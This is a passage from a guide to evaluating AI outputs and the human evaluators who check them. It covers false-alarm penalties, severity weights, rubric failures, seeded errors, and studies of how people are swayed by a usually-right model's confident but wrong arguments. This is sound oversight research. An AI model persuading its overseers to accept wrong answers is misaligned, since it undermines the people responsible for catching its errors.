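The contractors saw four critiques of the same code together and didn't know who or what had written them. They also saw a description of the known bug. They agreed with each other more often when they had this description, which is a good reason to prepare a reference even when people will do the scoring.

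Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also to contain something false or trivial. CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, but it also produced many more invented bugs and nitpicks. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

McAleese and colleagues could also adjust the length of the critiques. For each program, they generated 28 candidates and picked the one with the highest value of

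reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that covered more problems but also contained more false claims. The researchers didn't know which balance of the two would help human annotators most, and finding out would have required separate training data for each setting.

For human evaluators, one can set the balance with an explicit penalty:

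score = real errors reported − *c* × false alarms

Suppose a score adds one point for each real error an evaluator reports and subtracts *c* points for each false alarm. Reporting a suspected error then raises the expected score when the evaluator's probability that it is real is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With no penalty, every guess is worth reporting, while *c* = 1 rewards reporting only suspicions that are more likely to be right than wrong. One way to choose *c* is to compare the harm from a false alarm with the harm from a missed error. If a programmer needs 15 minutes to dismiss a false alarm and loses an hour to an overlooked bug, *c* is 0.25, and evaluators should report anything they consider more than 20 percent likely to be an error.

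Nitpicks need their own rule because they are real faults. Evaluators can fill their lists with nitpicks if they count as errors found, but lose points for true statements if they count as false alarms. The simplest solution is to give nitpicks no points and put them in a separate field, where readers can skip them. CriticGPT's raters answered a single question covering both invented bugs and nitpicks, so a bad rating could mean the critique was false or merely petty.

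MetaCritique, a 2024 method for scoring critiques, applies precision and recall to the individual claims in a critique. Precision is the share of the critique's claims that are true, and recall is the share of a reference critique's claims that the critique also makes. Suppose someone writes that the hills program skips a repeated height, that the exercise requires three lines and that the sorting is in the wrong order. Two of the three claims are true, so precision is 0.67. If the reference makes those two true claims and two others, recall is 0.50.

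This shows which part of a mostly good explanation is false. But if every claim counts equally, an evaluator can raise precision to 0.75 by adding the true but useless claim that the program reads ten heights.

### Severity weights

Counting errors equally favours evaluators who find many small ones. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the catalogue of translation errors, instead weights errors by severity. In Freitag and colleagues' version, a minor error counts for 1 point and a major one for 5. A minor punctuation error counts for only 0.1, and an entirely garbled passage counts for 25.

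Suppose a translated paragraph from a medicine leaflet gives the wrong number of doses per day, which is a major error. It also contains two awkward phrases and a missing comma:

5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1 penalty points

The same weights can be used to score an evaluation of the translation. An evaluator who reports the comma and both phrases has found three of the four errors, or 75 percent, but only 2.1 of the 7.1 points, or 30 percent. An evaluator who reports only the wrong dose has found 25 percent of the errors but 70 percent of the points. The weighted scores fit the purpose much better because a wrong dose could harm a patient far more than a missing comma.

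The exact weights are a convention, and rankings can depend on them. If a major error deducts 5 points and a minor error deducts 1, a translation with one major error ranks higher than one with six minor errors. If a major error deducts 10 points, the order reverses. Anyone who uses severity weights should try a few reasonable values and report whether the ranking changes.

Some errors shouldn't be part of a sum. With these weights, five awkward phrases count as much as a wrong dose, which makes no sense for a medicine leaflet. A gate works better here, so that a translation with a dangerous error fails whatever the rest is like. Shao and colleagues' rubric for proofs has such a gate for fatal errors.

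### The objection from longer and more ambitious work

Longer outputs offer more chances to make mistakes, so a score that subtracts points for errors can favour short, cautious ones. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* describes a national assessment the company ran, in which a mix of teachers and AI judged about 4,000 school essays on the Battle of Hastings. The company then had an AI check the factual claims in a sample of the essays. Those with more false statements had received better scores on average.

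One of the highest-scoring essays began by dating the battle to February 1066 instead of October. One of the lowest-scoring was very short and contained no factual errors. The company argues that pupils who attempt more also get more wrong, and that a pupil who doesn't know the date loses nothing by leaving it out. If teachers deducted points for every error, pupils would learn to write less.

This is informal evidence from a company that sells assessments, and its post doesn't report how strong the correlation is. The argument about incentives is still sound, and it applies to evaluations too. Someone who writes only "wrong" can't make a false claim about the error. If the score only subtracts points for false statements, this person scores higher than a colleague who gives a good explanation with one mistake.

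Dividing the number of errors by the length of the text adjusts for length, but it lets a writer improve the score by padding. A 2,000-word report with four errors has two per thousand words, so it scores better than a 300-word report with one error, which has 3.3. A reader of the post suggested ignoring false statements and rewarding only true ones, but that would bring back the incentive to write long lists.

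No More Marking recommends testing facts with a separate quiz, in which every pupil answers the same questions, and judging essays by asking which of two is better. A form for evaluators can work like the quiz by requiring everyone to name a step, give a reason and propose a correction, so that nobody can avoid mistakes by leaving those fields empty. For long outputs with no natural list of questions, such as research reports, it makes sense to list the errors next to an overall judgement of usefulness, without subtracting one from the other.

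### Credit after an early mistake

Two evaluators can agree completely about an error and still give different scores, because each has to decide how much credit later steps earn after an early one goes wrong. In the baker's problem, the only mistake is in step 2. If only steps with true results earn credit, the solution gets 1 point out of 5. If later steps also earn credit when they follow correctly from the wrong number, which teachers call follow-through credit, it gets 4.

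In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found many such disputes between models and expert graders. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and had four models grade them with the experts' rubric. No model matched the experts' score exactly more than 38 percent of the time. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers, the two graders gave the same score 82 percent of the time and never differed by two points or more.

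In one problem, students had to simplify a trigonometric function and then answer questions about it. One student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of the correct sin 2x and used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. The expert gave 2 points out of 14, and Gemini 3 Pro gave 11. Gemini identified the mistake and labeled it major, but gave full credit for two of the later results and partial credit for others.

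Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini's score differed from the experts' by at least two points. In 26, they disagreed about how severely to penalise a mistake, often involving follow-through credit. Another 20 disagreements concerned gaps in the logic, and 18 concerned skipped steps or unusual presentation.

The close agreement between the human graders shows that people can apply the rubric consistently. It doesn't show that the rubric is right to refuse follow-through credit, which some exam boards give. Whether to give it depends on what the score is for. A teacher may want to know whether a student can do the later steps, while a developer whose users rely on the final answer may not care that the model carried the wrong number forward correctly.

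Instructions alone may not be enough to align a model with the chosen rule. When Gemini was prompted in three other ways, the share of its scores that were off by at least two points rose from 28.7 percent to between 31.2 and 34.8 percent. The problem seems smaller for AI outputs. When Gemini graded language models' solutions to the same problems, only 12.8 percent of its scores were off by that much.

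### Reasons that contradict the score

Gemini's reasons were better than its score in the trigonometry example, and the same thing happened with a problem about sequences. Gemini pointed out that the student had checked only the first few terms and had made a mistake in a sum, but it gave 10 points out of 14, while the expert gave 5. Anyone who compared only the scores would conclude that Gemini had missed the errors, and might train it to find errors it was already finding.

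A human evaluator may call an error fatal and still give the output 9 out of 10. It is usually best to return the evaluation and ask which part is wrong, because the evaluator may have mistyped the score or exaggerated the error. If that takes too long, the people running the project can drop the evaluator's own score and calculate one from the severities the evaluator assigned. The score then always fits the listed errors, although people can still disagree about the severities.

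*Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes having a model derive the score from the evaluator's written explanation. Crowdworkers labelled answers to questions about news articles as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything, and wrote an explanation for each. GPT-4 then used the label, the explanation and a rubric to give each answer a score from 0 to 100. The rubric gives a complete answer 100, deducts 5 to 30 points for missing minor details, and deducts at least 40 for missing a major part.

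Three experts applied the same rubric by hand to 145 of these judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 for a fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0. Without the rubric, GPT-4's scores differed by 12.9 points.

Most of the improvement probably came from better spacing between the labels rather than from the individual explanations. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave every answer with the same label the average of GPT-4's scores for that label, the difference from the experts' scores was 8.4 points, almost as small as with GPT-4's individual scores. For answers that were missing major information, this fixed conversion was closer to the experts than GPT-4 was. Rescaling also left agreement between crowdworkers almost unchanged.

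This method lets developers write the rubric after the evaluations are in. If a developer later decides that missing safety warnings matter more than missing background, a model or a person can rescore the old explanations without rereading the outputs. Labels without explanations can't be rescored this way. But rescaling shouldn't be used to hide contradictions. If an evaluator labels an error "minor" but explains that half the answer is missing, a score in the middle fits neither the label nor the explanation, and a person should look at the case.

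### How a scoring rubric fails

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine ways in which a rubric can fail. They developed the list, called RIFT, from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics for AI outputs, but it also works for rubrics that score evaluations. The examples here are made up:

| Failure | Example in a rubric for evaluations |
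| --- | --- |
| Subjective language | "The explanation is good," with no description of what that means |
| Ungrounded verification | "The reported error is real," with no reference and no way to check |
| Bundled requirements | 10 points for the right step, reason and repair together, with no partial credit |
| Missing criteria | Nothing about false alarms |
| Rigidity | The explanation must contain the word "duplicate" |
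| Redundancy | Separate points for "locates the error" and "names the faulty line" |
| Hackability | One point for every error reported, real or not |
| Misalignment | Points for encouraging the author of the program |
| Miscalibrated weighting | 5 points for following the format and 1 for finding the error |

Bundled requirements resemble a strict gate, except that a project chooses a gate deliberately. A gate makes sense when a partly right evaluation is useless, but bundling is a fault if scorers have to invent their own partial credit.

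Bad weights are easy to miss because each criterion looks sensible by itself. Aich and colleagues examined 60 expert-written rubrics from two tests of AI agents. They had GPT-5.5 play five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential, then compared the votes with the weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the less essential criteria tended to have more weight. Since the five experts were simulated, some of these cases may be GPT-5.5's mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

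The researchers also calculated how much of the score survives when an output fails one essential criterion and meets all the others:

score kept = 1 − weight of the failed criterion / total weight

In the worst case for each rubric, outputs kept 95 percent of the score on average, which shows that a long checklist can make an essential failure look trivial. The weights weren't necessarily bad, because failing any one of 20 equally weighted criteria also leaves 95 percent. A gate or a large penalty for essential failures could prevent this problem, though the study didn't test either.

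Asking a model to review the rubric is not very reliable. Aich and colleagues damaged sound rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault or say there was none. It was right 56.7 percent of the time, and it recognised only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier identified the type of damage 75 percent of the time, but it compared each rubric with its undamaged original, which someone writing a new rubric doesn't have.

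An easier test is to score a few evaluations whose ranking is already clear. For the hills program, these could be a bare "wrong", a list of objections to every line of the code, and the level 4 evaluation from the table. If the list of objections scores highest, the rubric probably gives credit for errors found but doesn't subtract for false alarms.

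## Instructing and checking evaluators

A rubric can give credit for a reason or a correction, but evaluators will reliably supply these only if the instructions ask for them. The people running a project also need to check whether evaluators catch the errors in an output, because a confident, well-written evaluation can still miss most of the errors.

### A model set of instructions

The instructions below give a workable order for the parts of an evaluation. Those marked "Practice" are based on reasoning and on projects that have used them, not on a comparison with evaluators who worked differently.

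| | Instruction to the evaluator | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the task and the output, and write down your verdict before you read anyone's argument about the output. | Indirect evidence |
| 2 | Go through the output one step or sentence at a time and judge each one. | Practice |
| 3 | Quote the passage that contains the error. | Evidence from a related task |
| 4 | Say which fact or rule the passage breaks and what follows from the error. | Practice |
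| 5 | Give the correction, or a case in which the output fails. | Practice |
| 6 | List the sources you used, and say how confident you are, from 0 to 100 percent. | Practice |
| 7 | If you can't decide, write "cannot tell" and say what you would need to know. | Practice, though one project chose the opposite |

People who read an argument first tend to look for things that support it, so the Python650 annotators gave their verdicts and test cases before they saw GPT-4's arguments. Often the output is itself an argument, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. If the problem is short enough, evaluators should try it before reading the solution. Someone who has already calculated a car's average speed as 48 kilometres per hour is less likely to be persuaded by a tidy calculation that gives 50. Evaluators may change their verdicts after reading the arguments, but the form should keep both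 versions so that researchers can check how often the arguments changed people's minds and whether the changes were for the better.

Having evaluators judge each sentence, as the CELS reviewers did, makes skimming harder and records what they accepted. This is slow on long outputs, so evaluators could do it only for the passages on which the conclusion depends. The form can also include different questions for different verdicts. In Adversarial MedQA, Recchia and colleagues required clinicians who thought GPT-4's answer was wrong to comment separately on its argument for that answer and its argument against the right one. Clinicians who thought the answer was right but the reasoning was bad had to say what was wrong with the reasoning.

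A quotation shows exactly which words the evaluator objects to, and a program can check that those words occur in the output. The reason and the correction let someone else test the objection. Sources save that person time, because they can open in a minute a page that took the evaluator half an hour to find. Stated confidence is useful if the project compares it with results. About 80 percent of the judgements an evaluator makes with 80 percent confidence should turn out to be right.

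An evaluator who has to choose between "correct" and "flawed" may guess, and nobody can later distinguish the guess from a real finding. Allowing "cannot tell" reduces this risk, but it may also give unsure evaluators an easy way out. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, left out a neutral option for that reason when they had online workers rate how relevant web pages were to a search. This makes sense for a rating, where even a slight leaning is informative. If evaluators who answer "cannot tell" have to write down what they would need to know, the option becomes less attractive as a shortcut. The project can also compare how often different evaluators use it on the same outputs.

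Instructions should be short. McDonnell and colleagues began with detailed definitions and examples for each rating. Workers complained about the amount of reading and were unsure whether pages fitted the definitions, and each new batch of pages brought more borderline cases. The researchers settled on a brief text and four plainly named ratings. They note that even Google's extremely detailed guidelines for raters contain the phrase "use your judgment" 22 times. Evaluators of AI outputs need some rules, for instance on whether to report inherited errors, but rare cases can go in a separate list to consult when needed.

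### Whether asking for reasons improves judgements

McDonnell and colleagues tested whether people judge better when they have to support their judgement. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated 700 web pages. In one version they gave only a rating, and in another they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their rating. The researchers compared the ratings with those from TREC, a long-running series of tests of search systems.

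| Task | People per page | Pages rightly judged relevant or not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating only | 1 | 65% |
| Rating and quotation | 1 | 80% |
| Rating only | 5 | 86% |
| Rating and quotation | 5 | 92% |
| Rating and quotation, keeping only ratings with similar quotations | 5 | 96% |

The improvement from 65 to 80 percent came just from asking for a quotation, since nobody used the quotations to correct or discard ratings. Agreement between workers also rose, from 0.61 to 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. For the last row, a program compared the quotations and kept the ratings of workers who had chosen similar passages, and those ratings were more accurate.

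Practised workers needed little extra time, with those who did at least 20 tasks averaging 29 seconds with a quotation and 27 without. They were only 8 percent of all workers, though they supplied about half of the judgements, and even they took longer to reach full speed when they had to find a quotation. McDonnell and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which marking the supporting words roughly doubled the time two trusted annotators needed.

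Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and both versions paid five cents, so careless workers may have avoided the one that required more effort. Part of the gain would then come from having better workers, not from the same workers taking more care. A project that recruits online would benefit either way, but one with a fixed team might see a smaller gain.

Judging relevance also differs from checking AI outputs. A worker can show why a page is relevant to "dogs for adoption" by copying a sentence about rescue dogs, but an evaluator who quotes a false sentence still has to explain what is wrong with it. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) describes the same group's later use of the method for about 25,000 judgements. A test by other researchers on outputs with known errors would be more informative than another large set of relevance ratings.

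### Questioning a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments by Recchia and colleagues on how people judge the answers of a model that knows more than they do. In the first, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, but they couldn't look anything up. (One passage in the paper names GPT-4, but the method section and the appendix both give GPT-3.5.) The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

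A tutorial suggested that participants look for the model's errors by asking it for specific facts, asking it about each option separately, or resetting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

Participants were right 55 percent of the time before the conversation and 71 percent afterwards, still below the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. The model had been wrong 192 times, once per participant, and participants got 72 of those questions right. But they also got wrong about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly.

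Good questioning explains only some of the 72 successes. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer this time. In 40, participants drew out a contradiction, put together the answer from several replies, or did both. In six of the other 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, and in four, the participant had apparently meant to choose the other option. Catching contradictions may also stop working as models become more consistent, because a model can be consistently wrong.

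Half of the participants began by reading two arguments written by the model, one for each option. They scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, but the planned test showed no clear difference in how much the two groups improved. Reading the arguments did make people move less towards the model's original answer, and they were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, so it needs repeating.

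Some participants also learned that they would receive a £6 bonus if a model that imitated their questioning improved its accuracy by ten percentage points on other questions. The offer had no significant effect on their answers. Nobody earned the bonus, although one person's method came close, raising the model's score from 75 to 84.9 percent.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could talk to a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, which works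 only while people know things that the model doesn't. But hard questions may also lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so conversation length can't show which strategy people used.

### Researching the model's answer

The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers based in Britain each worked through 48 questions. For every question, they estimated how likely each option was, read GPT-4's written answer and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions.

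Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. In one question, participants had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed only in the verb, and the first suggestion on the list was to look up both verbs.

The lists didn't help. Participants who had them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who had only GPT-4's answer. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions would usefully guide a non-expert's research, although every list for a wrong answer contained at least one that could. Working through a list also takes time that people could spend following up their own doubts.

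Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching the web, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a participant confirms can make the conclusion look more credible. Evaluators should therefore start by checking the claim that would overturn the conclusion if it were false.

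Ten more people answered the questions using only the web, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6 and 87.5 percent, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored only 50.0 and 58.3 percent. Perhaps seeing GPT-4's answer helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones. This result can't establish that, because the group was small and wasn't randomly assigned, but it would be worth testing on skilled evaluators, since most projects want to hire them.

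The researchers changed the payment and the rules on written reasons partway through:

| | First wave (67 people) | Second wave (39 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic pay | $17.50 per question | $17.50 per question, plus $20 for reading the instructions |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions |
| Written reasons | Optional, with $100 for giving them | Required, with no extra pay |
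| Accuracy with GPT-4's answer only | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy with the research list as well | 72% | 75% |

People without the research list were equally accurate in both waves, even though those in the second could earn up to $675 in bonuses and had to write down their reasons. This is only weak evidence against both measures, because the researchers didn't assign people to waves at random and changed several things at once, including when people could stop researching. Many people in the first wave may also have written reasons, since doing so raised their pay by 12 percent.

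In the first wave, people with the research list did significantly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second. Better incentives may have encouraged people to ignore unhelpful suggestions, or the second wave may have been too small to show a difference.

Both experiments give reason to withhold the model's argument until evaluators have investigated for themselves. They don't prove that this order is better, because participants in the second experiment made their first estimate without doing any research. To test the order directly, researchers could have one group do research before reading the model's answer and another group do it afterwards. If evaluators have to see an argument early, showing them arguments for both sides is probably safer. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues in which judges heard from only one model, which argued for the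 wrong answer half the time. The stronger that model was, the more often the judges agreed with it and the less accurate they became.

### Telling evaluators how often the model is wrong

In *Confirmation bias*, participants knew that the model was usually right. Adversarial MedQA provides a rough test of telling evaluators that a model is usually wrong. Recchia and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, but didn't tell the clinicians this for the first 149 questions. For the remaining 170, they told the clinicians that the model got only 20 percent right according to the answer key.

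| | Agreement with the key before | Agreement with the key after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clinician who answered all 319 questions | 45.6% | 57.6% |
| Nine other clinicians, who divided the questions among them | 53.7% | 54.1% |

The first clinician also agreed with GPT-4 less often after the warning (57.6 percent, down from 69.1 percent). The other clinicians' results barely changed, so the later questions were probably not much easier. But the first clinician answered far more questions than anyone else and might have improved through practice alone. Only an experiment that gave the warning to randomly chosen evaluators could separate the effect of the warning from that of practice.

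A warning is also more likely to help when the model is nearly always wrong, because extra suspicion is then usually justified. If evaluators gave the same scrutiny to a model that is right 95 percent of the time, they might mostly add false alarms. Projects that disclose an error rate should therefore also check how disclosure affects evaluations of correct outputs. A reasonable compromise is to tell evaluators that the set includes outputs chosen or altered to contain errors, without saying how many.

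### Help from model-written critiques

In 2022, model-written critiques of summaries helped Saunders and colleagues' evaluators, who could check a criticism by comparing the summary with the original text. A criticism of a medical diagnosis or a legal argument is much harder for a non-expert to check, so critiques may help less with those tasks.

Later results are mixed. People who edited CriticGPT's comments on code helped mainly by removing false alarms, and translators who revised a model's error marks rarely added marks to segments the model had left unmarked. Evaluators who rely on a model's critiques this way will miss the errors it didn't catch.

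Recchia and colleagues cite a broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to do better on creating content. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination usually fell short of the AI alone. The AI systems in these experiments are old, but current models are stronger, so cases where the AI is better are now more common.

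False alarms from a good critic can also waste evaluators' time or lead them to reject good outputs. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, and a critic reports an error in 90 percent of the flawed outputs and 30 percent of the correct ones. It raises 18 justified objections and 24 false ones. Evaluators who accept every objection reject 24 good outputs. If they instead investigate every objection and take 15 minutes to dismiss each false one, they spend six hours on false alarms.

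It is sensible to have evaluators write their own report before they open the critique, then mark each of the critique's claims as confirmed, refuted or undecided. The form should record which errors came from the critic. Otherwise no one can tell whether evaluators are finding errors themselves, or whether the critic catches enough real errors to justify its false alarms. Critics should also have to supply evidence that evaluators can check quickly, such as a failing input or a quotation from a source.

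### Seeded errors

The surest way to learn whether evaluators find errors is to give them outputs with known errors. The BMJ, a medical journal, tested its reviewers this way in the 1990s. Researchers took a paper that the journal was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16 percent found none.

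Reviewers found about as many errors whether or not they knew the authors' names, and whether or not they had to sign their reports. Reviewers who didn't know they were part of a study did about as well as those who knew.

Journal reviewers write advice for an editor, and some may stop listing problems once they have found a reason to reject the paper, but this probably doesn't explain most of the missed errors. In a later trial with nine major errors in each paper, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more of them than those who didn't. The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the others.

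Seeded errors can also help a project estimate how many natural errors its evaluators miss:

natural errors in the batch ≈ natural errors found / share of seeded errors found

Suppose an evaluator finds 12 of 20 seeded errors in a batch of reports, and 30 natural ones. She found 60 percent of the seeded errors, so the batch probably contains about 50 natural errors, of which she missed about 20. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 seeded errors, her real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, which would put the number of natural errors between 38 and 77.

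The estimate also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as natural ones. For Python650, Recchia and colleagues kept only the seeded bugs that GPT-4 had failed to detect when asked to check the program. An evaluator's success rate on these bugs would probably understate her success on ordinary ones. Obvious seeded errors, such as a random word in a sentence, have the opposite effect. To check whether seeded errors are realistic, projects can compare them with natural errors that experts have already confirmed in older outputs.

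The test should also include correct outputs, or evaluators who object to everything will do well. Each test item should come with the reason for its reference verdict, which evaluators can see afterwards and dispute. McDonnell and colleagues describe such a system at CrowdFlower, a company that ran online tasks. Clients could attach reasons to their test questions, and workers who disagreed could appeal. Appeals sometimes show that the reference verdict was wrong.

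### What training adds

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training helps reviewers find more errors. They randomly assigned a medical journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-study package or no training. Before the training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in a test paper. Across all three groups, the averages for the next two papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

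According to a summary by ASAPbio, a scientific publishing non-profit, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon after the training. Six months later, there was no evidence of a benefit. Trained reviewers spent no more time on their reviews but were more likely to recommend rejection. Training may have made them stricter as well as more observant, which is another reason to include correct outputs in any test.

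Other studies of peer review are not much more encouraging. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers' reporting was. An earlier meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers. The trials tested workshops, mentoring by a senior reviewer and feedback through an editor's ratings. Together, they showed no effect on review quality, though results varied widely between trials.

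Training for evaluators of AI outputs could be more specific than training for peer reviewers. A workshop on peer review has to cover topics from statistics to the tone of a report, while an evaluator of programs can practise on programs and learn after each one which errors she missed. This makes such training worth trying but doesn't show that it works. Because the BMJ reviewers' improvement faded, a project should keep testing evaluators after training and repeat the practice if their scores fall.

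Worked examples can show evaluators what a sufficient explanation looks like. They should include a correct output and a case that ends in "cannot tell", so that people don't learn to expect an error every time. A few comprehension questions can then test whether someone has understood the instructions. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who got more than three of these wrong or averaged less than two minutes per question.

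Good evaluators' methods can be hard to pass on, at least to models. Recchia and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best web researchers had worked. When it then imitated their research on 362 new questions, its answers were no more accurate than when the team simply asked it the questions.

### Second readers

A second reader can catch mistakes that training and instructions don't prevent. McDonnell and colleagues showed reviewers one worker's rating of a web page and the quotation supporting it, and asked whether they agreed. Accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent with one reviewer per page, and to 96 percent with four. Accuracy was also 96 percent when five people worked separately and a program then compared their quotations.

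The paper also reports that reviewers corrected 82 percent of the first worker's mistakes without adding any new ones. This can't describe a single reviewer, because it implies 96 percent accuracy, so it probably refers to the combined judgement of all four. Reviewing also saved almost no time, taking an average of 26 seconds compared with 29 for the original task.

Second readers who see the first evaluation may defer to it, much as people deferred to GPT-4. For important outputs, it is safer to have the second reader work independently and compare the two evaluations afterwards. For routine work, a second reader can check only a random sample, plus any evaluation with low stated confidence, no sources or a verdict that differs from a model critic's.

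### Time and pay

If the clinicians' average was close to their median of 29 minutes per question, two of them needed about 300 hours in total for the 319 questions in Adversarial MedQA. The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* covered 5,088 person-question pairs. At 20 minutes each, that comes to about 1,700 hours of research and about $89,000 in basic pay.

A project that pays by the item should measure how long a careful evaluation takes and set the rate accordingly. Otherwise evaluators earn less for their time when they open a source or test another input. Time alone doesn't guarantee good evaluations, though. In the trial that tested training, the BMJ's reviewers spent almost two hours on a paper and still missed about two thirds of the major errors.

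A project can pay bonuses for accuracy only on outputs whose errors are already known, which in practice means seeded items and adjudicated cases. The two experiments with bonuses give little reason to expect a large effect.
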